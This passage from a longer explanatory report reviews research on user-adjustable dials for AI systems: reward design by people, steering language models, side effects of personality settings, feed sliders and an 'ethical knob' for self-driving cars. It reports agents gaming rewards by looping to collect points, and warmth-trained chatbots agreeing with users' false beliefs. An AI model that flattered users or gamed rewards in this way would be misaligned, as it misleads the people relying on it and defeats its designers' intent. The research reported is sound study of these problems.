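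Testing and adjusting didn't reliably lead people to better rewards either. Of the 22 participants who tried several sets of reward values and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had already tried a set that did much better with at least one standard learning method. One of them tried −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, and an agent using those values spent about 138,000 steps not hungry over 5,000 practice rounds. The participant then settled on −5, 15, 5 and 100, which produced only about 1,000 such steps with the same learning method.

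The same rewards can also produce different behavior when someone changes a setting in the learning software. In one of the researchers' tests, every state earned −1 except the best one, which earned 0.1. When a reward one step later counted 80% as much as an immediate one, agents spent an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 training steps not hungry. When it counted 99% as much, the range was 5,000 to 20,000. A company could make a change like this in an update, and a user's dials would look the same.

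### What people without training managed

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that people recruited online did about as well with rewards as with goals on some easier tasks. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each video, they wrote two sets of instructions meant to produce the same behavior.

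Participants specified a goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end. They specified a reward by filling in a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true. For example, a robot might get 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers expected goals to be easier, but people got 47% of the rewards right and 18% of the goals.

Most of the wrong goals included conditions that were true for only part of the video. For instance, people ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts it down at the end. This makes the goal impossible, because the robot can't finish with the suitcase both in its hand and on the floor. This mistake matters less in a reward table, which can give points for picking the suitcase up and more points for putting it down.

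Two follow-up experiments removed most of the difference.

| Version | People | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15, three tasks each | 18% | 47% |
| Video shows when a fact stops being true | 5, three tasks each | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, without actions | 15, one task each | 67% | 67% |

These are very small samples. In the second row, the gap between 73% and 67% is one answer out of fifteen. The researchers also counted a reward as correct if it allowed the behavior in the video, even if it allowed other behavior equally well. Four of the 45 rewards in the original experiment were like this, and counting them as incorrect lowers the share of correct rewards from 47% to 38%.

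Another fifteen people did the reverse and predicted behavior from finished instructions by picking one of three videos. They were right 91% of the time with rewards and 93% with goals, while guessing would have scored 33%. That high baseline makes it hard to compare these scores with the much lower ones for writing instructions.

In the original experiment, people wrote rewards at least as accurately as goals but found rewards harder to write. They took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and most said goals were easier and more intuitive. A company that chose based on which one users preferred would pick goals, even though goals led to more mistakes in that experiment.

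The tasks were also much simpler than most of what people would want from a household robot. Each had six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened by chance. Rani and colleagues point out that the agents also couldn't get stuck in loops. This removed the problem that so many people ran into in Hungry Thirsty, where an agent could stay in one place and keep collecting points.

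### Ranking goals instead of choosing numbers

Software can also let people avoid numbers altogether. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayalew, Wang and colleagues had 409 people program a simulated household robot by snapping together blocks on a screen. About two thirds had no programming experience. Each person used one of four methods on three of ten tasks, such as bringing coffee to someone who might be in any room.

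Two of the methods used reinforcement learning. In the full version, people listed the robot's goals, the actions it could take and the facts it should track. In the goals-only version, they listed just the goals, and the software included every possible action and fact. In both versions, people marked each goal as high, medium or low priority, which the software turned into rewards of 5, 3 or 1. The other two methods were standard ways of programming without rewards.

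| Method | What the user writes | Correct programs | Average length in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Actions in order | 72% | 6.2 |
| If-then rules | What to do when something happens | 68% | 10.2 |
| Goals only | Goals with priorities | 60% | 2.8 |
| Full problem | Goals with priorities, actions and facts | 51% | 8.7 |

The full version was clearly the worst. About half of the people who got it wrong had left out an action or a fact that the robot needed. For example, a robot can't learn to fetch coffee if its list of actions doesn't include picking things up.

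People who wrote step-by-step programs did significantly better than those who only named goals (p = 0.01), although Ayalew and colleagues conclude that the goals-only version performed similarly to the standard methods. Their conclusion holds for if-then rules, where the eight-point difference could be chance. Goals beat if-then rules in tasks with many possible situations, such as finding a toy that could be in any room, because the user didn't have to write a rule for each room. Programs made of goals were also much shorter, but people took about five minutes with every method.

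The most common mistake, made by 34% of the people who got the goals-only version wrong, was to list each step as a goal instead of the final result, much as people in the suitcase task ticked facts from the middle of the video. Another 20% described a goal that made sense to them but that the robot couldn't check, because it could sense only the room it was in and had no memory of the others.

Only one of the ten tasks needed priorities, so the experiment provides less evidence about them than its design suggests. In that task, the robot had to stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person came in. If avoiding the person has high priority and being in the kitchen has medium priority, the robot earns 5 for leaving when the person arrives and 3 for staying, so it leaves. If both have the same priority, it earns the same either way and has no reason to leave. Fifteen people who used the goals-only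 version failed to set a clear order.

Rewards also add up across steps, whatever priority the user gives each goal. If a robot can satisfy a low-priority goal for seven steps or a high-priority one for a single step, the low-priority goal earns more total reward. A user who chose "high" to mean "this comes first" would be surprised by this. The problem probably mattered little in these tasks, because most of them ended once the robot had done the job.

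### How much the software takes over

How much people had to work out for themselves seems to affect their success at least as much as their training does. The results look inconsistent only if we expect training to determine who succeeds.

| Experiment | What people had to supply | What made it easier | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues, trained people | Four rewards, plus a learning method and its settings | Only four states to score | 47% |
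| Rani and colleagues, original version | Points for facts combined with actions | A video of the right behavior, no chance events, no loops | 47% |
| Rani and colleagues, facts alone | Points for facts | The same, with fewer numbers to fill in | 67% |
| Ayalew and colleagues, full problem | Goals, priorities, actions and facts | Software chose the numbers | 51% |
| Ayalew and colleagues, goals only | Goals and priorities | Software chose the numbers and supplied the actions and facts | 60% |

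The trained people's rewards had to work in all twelve layouts of a game with an element of chance, while the beginners had to reproduce one behavior they had just watched. The two figures of 47% therefore don't show that beginners are as good as doctoral students. In both experiments with people recruited online, the success rate was higher when participants had less to fill in.

When software fills in the rest, however, its designers are making those choices. A user may mark a goal as high priority, but the designers decided that it counts five times as much as a low-priority one. A different ratio could change what the robot does when goals conflict. An interface that leaves users less to decide can therefore reduce mistakes, but it also gives them less control.

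All of these experiments were easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had decided in advance what the system should do. Participants only had to express that aim, and there was a right answer to check against. People who set rewards for their own robot also have to work out what they want, and they can tell a reward is wrong only by noticing that they dislike the result.

The problem of small rewards adding up also doesn't affect every dial. The value sliders for X sort one batch of posts at a time, so a weight of 0.3 can't accumulate into 60. A robot or an assistant that works for hours on someone's behalf is much more like the agent in the game. Its user could rank every outcome correctly and still find that it keeps collecting a small reward, as the agent did by staying in the water.

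## Do dials on language models change only what they name?

In most published tests, a dial on a language model changes some other qualities as well as the one on its label. Unlike a slider on a feed, which only reorders posts that other people have written, the dial changes the writing itself, so a user who asks for warmer answers may also get shorter or less accurate ones.

### How to give a language model a dial

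One method, which goes back to *SteerLM* (2023) by Dong, Wang and colleagues, is to train the model on answers labeled with scores. People score a set of answers for qualities such as helpfulness, humor and toxicity. A second model learns to predict those scores and labels many more answers. The main model then trains on questions paired with scores and learns to write answers that match them. A user who wants a funnier answer sends the same question with a higher humor score.

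A model trained this way imitates answers that have a given score, along with whatever else those answers have in common. If the funny answers in the training data are also careless about facts, setting a higher humor score will probably make the model more careless too.

Engineers can instead train a model to follow preference weights, which comes closer to a true reward dial. They need a separate scoring model for each quality, such as helpfulness or brevity. Before each practice answer, the software draws random weights, say 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for brevity, and adds them to the model's input. The scoring models then rate the answer, and the reward is the weighted sum of their scores. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for brevity earns 0.69 with those weights, but only 0.41 if they are reversed. Over many rounds, the model learns to write differently for different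 weights, much as the painting robot learned to follow its sliders. But the reward doesn't include qualities the scoring models don't measure, so those can change unnoticed.

Activation steering needs no retraining of the model. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, used it to add a slider from "budget" to "luxury" to a chatbot that suggests things like gifts. They collected answers that would suit people at each end of the scale, ran them through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. They then calculated the direction that best separates the two groups. While the model writes, the software adds that direction to its activity:

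new activity = old activity + slider setting × direction

Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers and the direction toward luxury was (2, −1). Setting the luxury slider to 0.5 would change activity of (3, 4) to (4, 3.5). If the first number also tends to be high when the model writes formally, the slider will make its answers more formal.

The setting has no natural unit. Bo and colleagues found that the text deteriorated outside a range that differed between models, so they relabeled their model's usable range as −100 to 100. They also let people steer only one quality at a time, because too much steering makes a model unstable.

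### Measuring what else moved

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure what a request changes by scoring each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They compute each score with a fixed formula and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The four scores place each text at a point in a space. The original text is one point, the text the user asked for is another, and the model's rewrite is a third.

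The distance between the request and the rewrite is the steering error. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

side effects = error at right angles to the requested direction / size of the actual change

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 and doesn't want the formality to change. The table shows three possible rewrites.

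| Rewrite | Difficulty | Formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the original | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Harder and more formal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| As hard as requested, but far more formal | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.71 |

In the middle row, the user asked for difficulty to rise by 0.4, but it rises by 0.3, which is 0.1 (a quarter) less than requested. Formality rises by 0.2, although the user didn't ask for this. The text moves 0.36 in total (the square root of 0.3² + 0.2²), and the ratio of the formality change to this total is 0.55.

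The first and last rewrites have the same steering error, although the first ignores the request and the last fulfills it but also changes the tone. A single score for how well a model follows instructions would hide this difference. A side-effect score of 0 means that all of the movement was in the requested direction, and 1 means that none of it was. At 0.71, the text has moved equally far in the requested direction and at right angles to it.

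### Larger models were better calibrated but still had side effects

Chang and colleagues gave models 2,048 rewriting requests, each naming three of the four qualities. The software added "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. It rounded requests and results to the same steps before comparing them, to avoid penalizing models for the vagueness of these words.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen3, and two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects barely improved. The best median for side effects was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B, so even its typical rewrite moved about as far in other directions as in the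 requested one.

The side-effect score also rises when a model changes the right qualities in the wrong proportions, so less than half of the change may have been in qualities nobody had mentioned. If someone asks for a much longer and slightly more formal text but gets a slightly longer and much more formal one, much of that error counts as a side effect. Every request included three of the four qualities, so wrong proportions could account for a good part of the total.

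Requests that named reading difficulty but not formality provide clearer evidence. When Llama 3.3 70B made a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal too. This link isn't built into the formulas, which measure difficulty by the length of words and sentences, and formality by the parts of speech used. The model was also less accurate when asked to move the two qualities in opposite directions, with a median error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 when asked to raise or lower both. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

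Telling a model that it "MUST not change anything else" didn't solve the problem. Generating several rewrites and keeping the closest one worked better. With four attempts, the small Llama 3.1 model reached a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for GPT-4.1 with one attempt. So the small model could produce better rewrites than it usually did on its first try. A product could use this method, but it would need more compute and a way to score whatever the user cares about.

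Training also helped, though mainly with following the request. The researchers trained the small Llama model on a simpler task with two qualities, difficulty and formality, and each request named only one of them.

| Llama 3.1 8B, average scores | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Rewarded only for avoiding side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
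| Rewarded for a low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Before training, the model barely followed the requests. In 13% of cases it copied the text word for word, which causes no side effects. Training on the steering error made it much more responsive, but side effects stayed about the same. Rewarding it only for avoiding side effects nearly eliminated them, but its output was then further from the requested change than the original text was.

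Chang and colleagues also report that training helped the model control difficulty and formality independently. Before training, side effects were 0.114 higher when a request moved the two in opposite directions than when it moved them together. After training, the gap was only 0.005. But it shrank mainly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 when requests moved the two together. When requests moved them in opposite directions, side effects fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

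The newest models in these tests date from spring 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Larger models were better calibrated, so newer ones may well be closer to what users mean by "slightly" or "much". The tests give less reason to expect that newer models will also have fewer side effects.

### Asking in words or steering from inside

Activation steering seems to cause more side effects than asking the model in words. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of making a model express a concept, using two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expressed the concept, whether it still addressed the question, and how fluent it was.

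The table gives results for the smaller Gemma model in English. A-PSR, one of the strongest activation steering methods, learns a direction from examples and adjusts its strength as the model writes. DiffMean subtracts the average activity for one group of examples from the average for the other.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
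| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the written instruction did, but its answers strayed further from the question. DiffMean was worse than the instruction in every column.

The researchers combined relevance and fluency with tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias and how the model handles harmful and harmless requests. On both Gemma models, no activation steering method expressed concepts more strongly than the written instruction without causing more side effects overall. When the researchers tried a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures, this result held in more than 99.8% of cases, and in about 90% when nearly all the weight fell on a few measures.

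Side effects generally grew as the steering got stronger. The harm a method did also varied by test. Methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests, for example, weren't consistently the ones that did the most damage on other tests. A company that checked only knowledge and fluency could therefore miss a change in what the model refuses to do.

Some weak settings improved scores on a knowledge test. Reversing the direction eliminated the gains or turned them into losses. This suggests that the concept and the knowledge were linked inside the model, because a random disturbance would have had a similar effect in both directions.

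The experiment probably makes side effects look larger than they would be for an ordinary style slider. The model was instructed to mention the concept even where it seemed out of context, so some loss of relevance was unavoidable. A formality slider wouldn't have to make an answer less relevant to the question. The steering methods were also trained on examples from a model that was allowed to be less than fully coherent. Both Gemma models are also small by current standards.

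Activation steering still has one clear advantage for a product with sliders. Its strength can vary continuously, whereas nobody can say how far apart the instructions "slightly more formal" and "somewhat more formal" are.

### A personality setting that affected everyone

Chatbot companies often offer a short list of personalities instead of separate sliders, and they rarely publish how they build them. OpenAI described how it built one, ChatGPT's "Nerdy" setting, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), after the setting had a strange side effect. The setting added instructions for the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, and OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for following this style.

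That reward favored answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, those that mentioned the creatures tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

But a third of the mentions came from answers without the setting. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training the creatures also became more common in answers without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI's explanation is that a habit learned under one condition can carry over to others, especially when engineers reuse the model's answers as training data. It later found many answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5.

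OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though the Nerdy setting was never available in it. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

These models are much newer than the ones Chang and colleagues tested, and the side effect spread to people who had never chosen the setting. Goblins are harmless and easy to count, but if the reward had instead made the model slightly more willing to agree with people, the change would have been much harder to notice.

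Users can also lose a personality they like. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts that the backlash led the company to restore it for paying users within about a day. People protested again when OpenAI moved to retire it permanently in February 2026. A personality setting is therefore less dependable than a slider whose meaning stays fixed, because the company can change or withdraw the whole personality.

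### Warmer models made more mistakes

Unwanted changes are more serious when they affect accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) produced warmer versions of 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations, meant to keep the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the warmer answers and compared them with the original models on questions that have a correct answer.

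The warm models made more mistakes on every kind of question. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The researchers then added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it is London. The figures below come from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little.

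| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 6.8 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models were therefore least reliable with people who were sad or mistaken, and a sad user may be especially likely to choose a warm setting. Some users may want a chatbot that agrees with them, but users can't tell from a label such as "warm" that they are also choosing more errors.

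Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm answers were shorter on average, but this explained little of the difference. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A company that relied on these tests would have missed most of the problem.

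The rewriting may still have softened some corrections along with the tone, which would have taught the models to be vague as well as warm. The comparison with cold answers can't rule this out, because the cold versions would have lost any such softness.

The researchers put their conclusion more cautiously in the version published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Both abstracts give an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, higher than the averages in the 2025 results.

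These models also had no dial, because the training made them warm to a fixed degree. The experiment therefore can't show whether a little warmth would reduce accuracy only a little. Many personality settings work at least partly through written instructions, which the researchers tested on two models. Instructions to be warm also increased errors, but by less than the training did and not on every task. The largest increases were 12 and 14 points, when users stated false beliefs.

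People may also find it harder to catch errors delivered in a friendly tone. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Being conversational isn't quite the same as being warm, but many personality settings are meant to produce both.

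### Getting a better match without feeling more in control

Bo and colleagues tested whether sliders helped people get what they wanted from a chatbot. Fourteen people used four versions of it for everyday planning, such as choosing gifts or restaurants. In one version, they moved a slider. In another, they chose between pairs of sample answers until the software settled on a setting. A third adjusted the setting based on their reactions in the conversation, and the last had no steering, so they could only type what they wanted.

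Before starting, participants rated their preferences on scales from 1 to 10, such as from budget to luxury. The software then measured whether the chatbot's answers were more like Yelp reviews of expensive places or of cheap ones. The table shows how strongly the answers correlated with the setting and with participants' stated preferences.

| Version | Setting and answers | Stated preference and answers |
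|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Choosing between examples | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learning from the conversation | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Typing only | – | 0.11 |

The slider did fairly well on both measures. Choosing between examples gave the best match with people's preferences, but the setting it produced had almost no relation to the answers. People seem to have corrected bad settings by typing, so the good match can't be due to the setting alone. One participant wanted something more luxurious but ended up with a setting of 75% toward budget, and then asked for "reputable or designer options".

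Typing could override the setting partly because of the model the researchers chose. They tried five models and ran the experiment with the only one in which a typed preference about cost significantly changed the steered answers. With another model, people might have been stuck with a bad setting.

The correlations are also less certain than they look. With only fourteen people, a correlation of 0.46 wouldn't normally be statistically significant, but the researchers report it as highly significant. They apparently counted each of the chatbot's replies as a separate data point, although replies to the same person aren't independent.

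The slider gave a better measured match, but none of the steered versions made people feel significantly more in control or more satisfied than typing did. Such a small experiment could easily miss a moderate difference. All fourteen people gave their highest rating for likely future use to a steered version. Six chose the slider, five chose learning from the conversation and three chose examples. Some liked deciding for themselves, while others preferred to let the software work it out.

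Sliders can also save people effort when they don't know what to ask for. The software in *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) generates thirty answers to a request, finds the main ways the model's internal activity varies between them, and turns up to three of these into sliders, which another language model names. For a description of a thunderstorm, the sliders were "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance". The first two sound as if they overlap, which would make them hard to combine, as with overlapping sliders on a feed.

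Sixteen people revised the same five texts once with sliders and once by typing instructions.

| Result | Typing | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, median rating from 1 to 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration, median rating | 5 | 2 |
| Success, median rating | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| People who felt more in control with it | 7 | 9 |
| People who would rather use it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

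The sliders clearly made the work easier, but participants were divided on whether the sliders gave them more control. Those who preferred typing liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted. The sliders were at a disadvantage here because the researchers told participants to rely on them instead of typing instructions, although DimSteer allows both. Several participants asked for a combination of the two.

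All sixteen people said the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and fifteen said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes in words. The sliders may have helped people discover what they wanted, or people may have wanted the changes because the software suggested them.

Participants mostly agreed that the labels described what the sliders did, but they were less sure that the sliders changed nothing else (median rating 4.5 out of 7). Thirteen of the sixteen used a view that highlights every change in the text, which lets people spot and undo an unwanted shift in tone. The view would help less with a factual error that the reader doesn't recognize.

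Mallavarapu and Gu relied only on participants' own ratings to measure how well the finished texts matched what they wanted. The median rating for getting the text to match what they had in mind was 5 out of 7 with typing and 6 with sliders, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.48). Because participants had stated their intended changes before seeing the sliders, independent readers could have compared both versions of each text with those statements, without knowing which came from the sliders.

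## What can a user's settings cost that user later, and other people?

Even when a user understands a dial and the system follows it exactly, the user may later regret the setting, and it may harm people who never chose it. With most feed and chatbot settings, the main risk is to the user, who can usually change them back. A car's settings can put strangers at risk, so the case for limiting them is much stronger.

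### Impulses and considered wishes

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that platforms misjudge what users want when they infer it from what users do, even if the platforms' only aim is to make users happy. A party host makes the same mistake by refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest ate nearly all of it, when the guest was hoping it wouldn't be refilled.

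Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self will behave.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each post is worth 2 to the considered self until that self has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Every post also takes time that would have been worth 1 to the user if spent on something else. After each post, there is a 10% chance that the considered self has had enough, so the user wants ten posts on average. If p is the share of posts that appeal to impulse, the user reads an average of p / (1 − p) more posts after having had enough, then reaches one that doesn't appeal to impulse and stops.

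| Posts that appeal to impulse | Average posts read per visit | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 29 | −9 |

In the last row, the considered self would be better off never opening the app. If a platform made its posts steadily more tempting, the user's visits would get longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

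Longer visits can also be good for the user. If the posts became more varied and the chance of having had enough fell to 5%, the user would want twenty posts and, with no impulsive reading, would get a benefit of 20. In a log of viewing times, that visit would look almost the same as the one with nineteen posts and a benefit of 1.

The model doesn't include a dial, but it suggests that the meaning of a setting depends on when the user chooses it. Someone who sets up their feed on a quiet Sunday afternoon is probably expressing a considered wish, while someone who asks for more celebrity gossip at midnight, forty videos into a session, may be acting on impulse. Instagram's plan to put its topic list between Reels would make the list easier to find, but also easier to change on impulse.

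Even a carefully chosen setting solves only part of the problem. If a user asks for more posts about history, the platform can still choose the ones that are hardest to stop watching.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's wishes as the person's actual preferences. This is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't always right, because people make resolutions they later find too strict. Someone who removes every joke from their feed in January may conclude by March, after calm reflection, that they were happier with the jokes.

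### What people get when they judge each post

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what a feed would contain if it followed people's stated wishes post by post. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

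Engagement ranking did poorly on politics. Its selections expressed more anger than those in the newest-first feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Readers wanted its political posts less than the newest-first feed's (by 0.18), although they liked its choices slightly more across all posts (by 0.06).

The researchers then built a third feed for each person. A post scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring posts made up the feed. It contained more happiness than the engagement feed and less anger, sadness and anxiety, and it was less partisan and hostile.

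The hostility fell mainly because people had rejected posts that attacked their own side, so the result isn't a clear win for asking people what they want. The share of political posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. The stated-preference and engagement feeds also didn't differ significantly in how their posts made people feel about either political side.

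The new feed was simulated, and nobody used it. The simulation also chose from only about twenty posts, half of which engagement ranking had already selected. Milli and colleagues point out that people might welcome civil posts from political opponents, but that the twenty may have included few such posts.

With only three possible scores, many posts tie, and the first version broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favor of posts without hostility between political groups, the feed contained far less of that hostility and didn't show people more posts from their own side than the two original feeds did. Judging by their own ratings, users gave up little, because the software was only choosing between posts they had rated equally. A platform could do the same with a slider, since sliders also leave many posts with equal or nearly equal scores.

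### Does control narrow what people see?

The evidence is mixed on whether following users' stated preferences shows them less from other groups. In the Twitter simulation, it meant fewer posts from political opponents. Milli and colleagues contrast this with Facebook research by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own group than ranking by engagement did. One explanation is that people favor their own race or religion partly by reflex and would rather not, but prefer their own political side even after thinking about it.

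Research on YouTube also suggests that people narrow their own viewing on purpose. Milli and colleagues cite studies that found people often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many observers had earlier blamed YouTube's recommendations.

The value sliders on X shifted feeds in a fairly consistent direction. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each value appeared before and after re-ranking, on a scale where the largest possible change was 42.4. Values concerned with other people's welfare rose by 4.47 on average, and those concerned with personal success and status by 1.27. Openness to change rose by 3.83, and values such as tradition and security by 1.31, so no group of values disappeared on average. Individual feeds may still have narrowed, because if one person mutes tradition and another mutes equality, the average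 may not show either loss.

Some people ask for variety when they have a control for it. In the film experiment, people put about half of the weight on diversity and novelty combined. If a company only lets users add or remove topics, they can easily narrow a feed but have no direct way to broaden it. So the effect of control on variety probably depends a good deal on which controls the company builds.

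### A limit on muting

To keep people from shutting out competing values completely, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can change how common a value is in their feed, with the limit set at a percentile of all users' feeds. For example, if 95% of users have feeds in which at least 4 posts in 100 express tradition, a limit at the 5th percentile means that someone who set the tradition slider to −1 would still see about 4 such posts in 100.

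They suggest setting the limits democratically, so that a company doesn't decide alone how much tradition everybody has to see. They also suggest looking for posts that express values the user has turned down but that are still widely appreciated.

Nobody has tested such a limit, and it has some drawbacks. If many users turn a value down, the 5th percentile falls too, unless the company keeps using the old figures. A limit based on what is common also protects popular values better than rare ones. And some people mute things to protect themselves. A person who has left a strict religious community may have good reasons to want no posts about obedience at all, and even four in a hundred could be too many.

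The evidence on narrowing is mixed, so a hard limit is difficult to justify for an ordinary feed. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile posts has some of the same effect without overriding anyone's settings.

### Asking a chatbot to agree

A chatbot can agree with users directly, beyond showing them posts they agree with as a feed can. This can make its answers less accurate, as happened with the models trained to be warm.

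Users may not mind the loss, just as most of the students who edited a model's rules chose rules that made sense over more accurate ones. Being told they are right feels good immediately, while the harm from a bad decision comes later.

A user's settings may also harm other people. Suppose a user has quarreled with a sister and asks a chatbot who was at fault. If the user has turned agreement up, the chatbot may take the user's side, and the sister, who has no access to the settings, may wait longer for an apology. A company could avoid much of this by letting the dial change how gently the chatbot disagrees, but not whether it does. However, the experiments on warmth suggest that it is hard to change one without changing the other.

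### The ethical knob

Philosophers and lawyers have discussed a much more dangerous dial for self-driving cars. If a crash is unavoidable, the car's software may have to choose between risking harm to its passenger and to someone outside. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) examines what would happen if the passenger could make that choice in advance.

The simplest version of the knob has an altruistic setting that favors other people, an egoistic one that favors the passengers, and an impartial one that counts everyone equally. A parent might turn it toward egoistic with a child on board and back when traveling alone.

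Real crashes involve probabilities, so the more realistic version is continuous. The setting x is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight on the other person's. The car compares two numbers and takes the course with the lower one:

cost of swerving = x × chance that swerving kills the passenger

cost of going straight = (1 − x) × chance that going straight kills the other person

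At a setting of 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as a stranger's. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risks are 0.30 for swerving (0.6 × 50%) and 0.36 for going straight (0.4 × 90%), so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is only 70%, the weighted risk of going straight falls to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

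The upper end of the scale is more extreme than it looks. At a setting of x, the car would impose a risk of up to (1 − x) / x on its passenger to save a pedestrian who would otherwise certainly die, as the table shows.

| Setting | Passenger's life counts | Largest risk to the passenger the car accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The same as the pedestrian's | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times as much | 67% |
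| 0.8 | 4 times as much | 25% |
| 0.95 | 19 times as much | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 times as much | 1.0% |

At a setting of 0.99, the car would kill the pedestrian rather than swerve, even though swerving would spare the pedestrian and carry only a 2% risk of killing the passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would excuse this. Many legal systems excuse people who harm others to save their own lives, but only if the harm is somewhat proportionate to the danger. Contissa and colleagues leave it to lawmakers and courts to decide how much selfishness to allow, and suggest that people who choose selfish settings should at least pay more for insurance.

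A legal rule would directly limit the knob's range. For example, if the law required a car to accept a 10% risk to its passenger to prevent a certain death, the knob's maximum setting would be about 0.91.

### The argument for one setting for everyone

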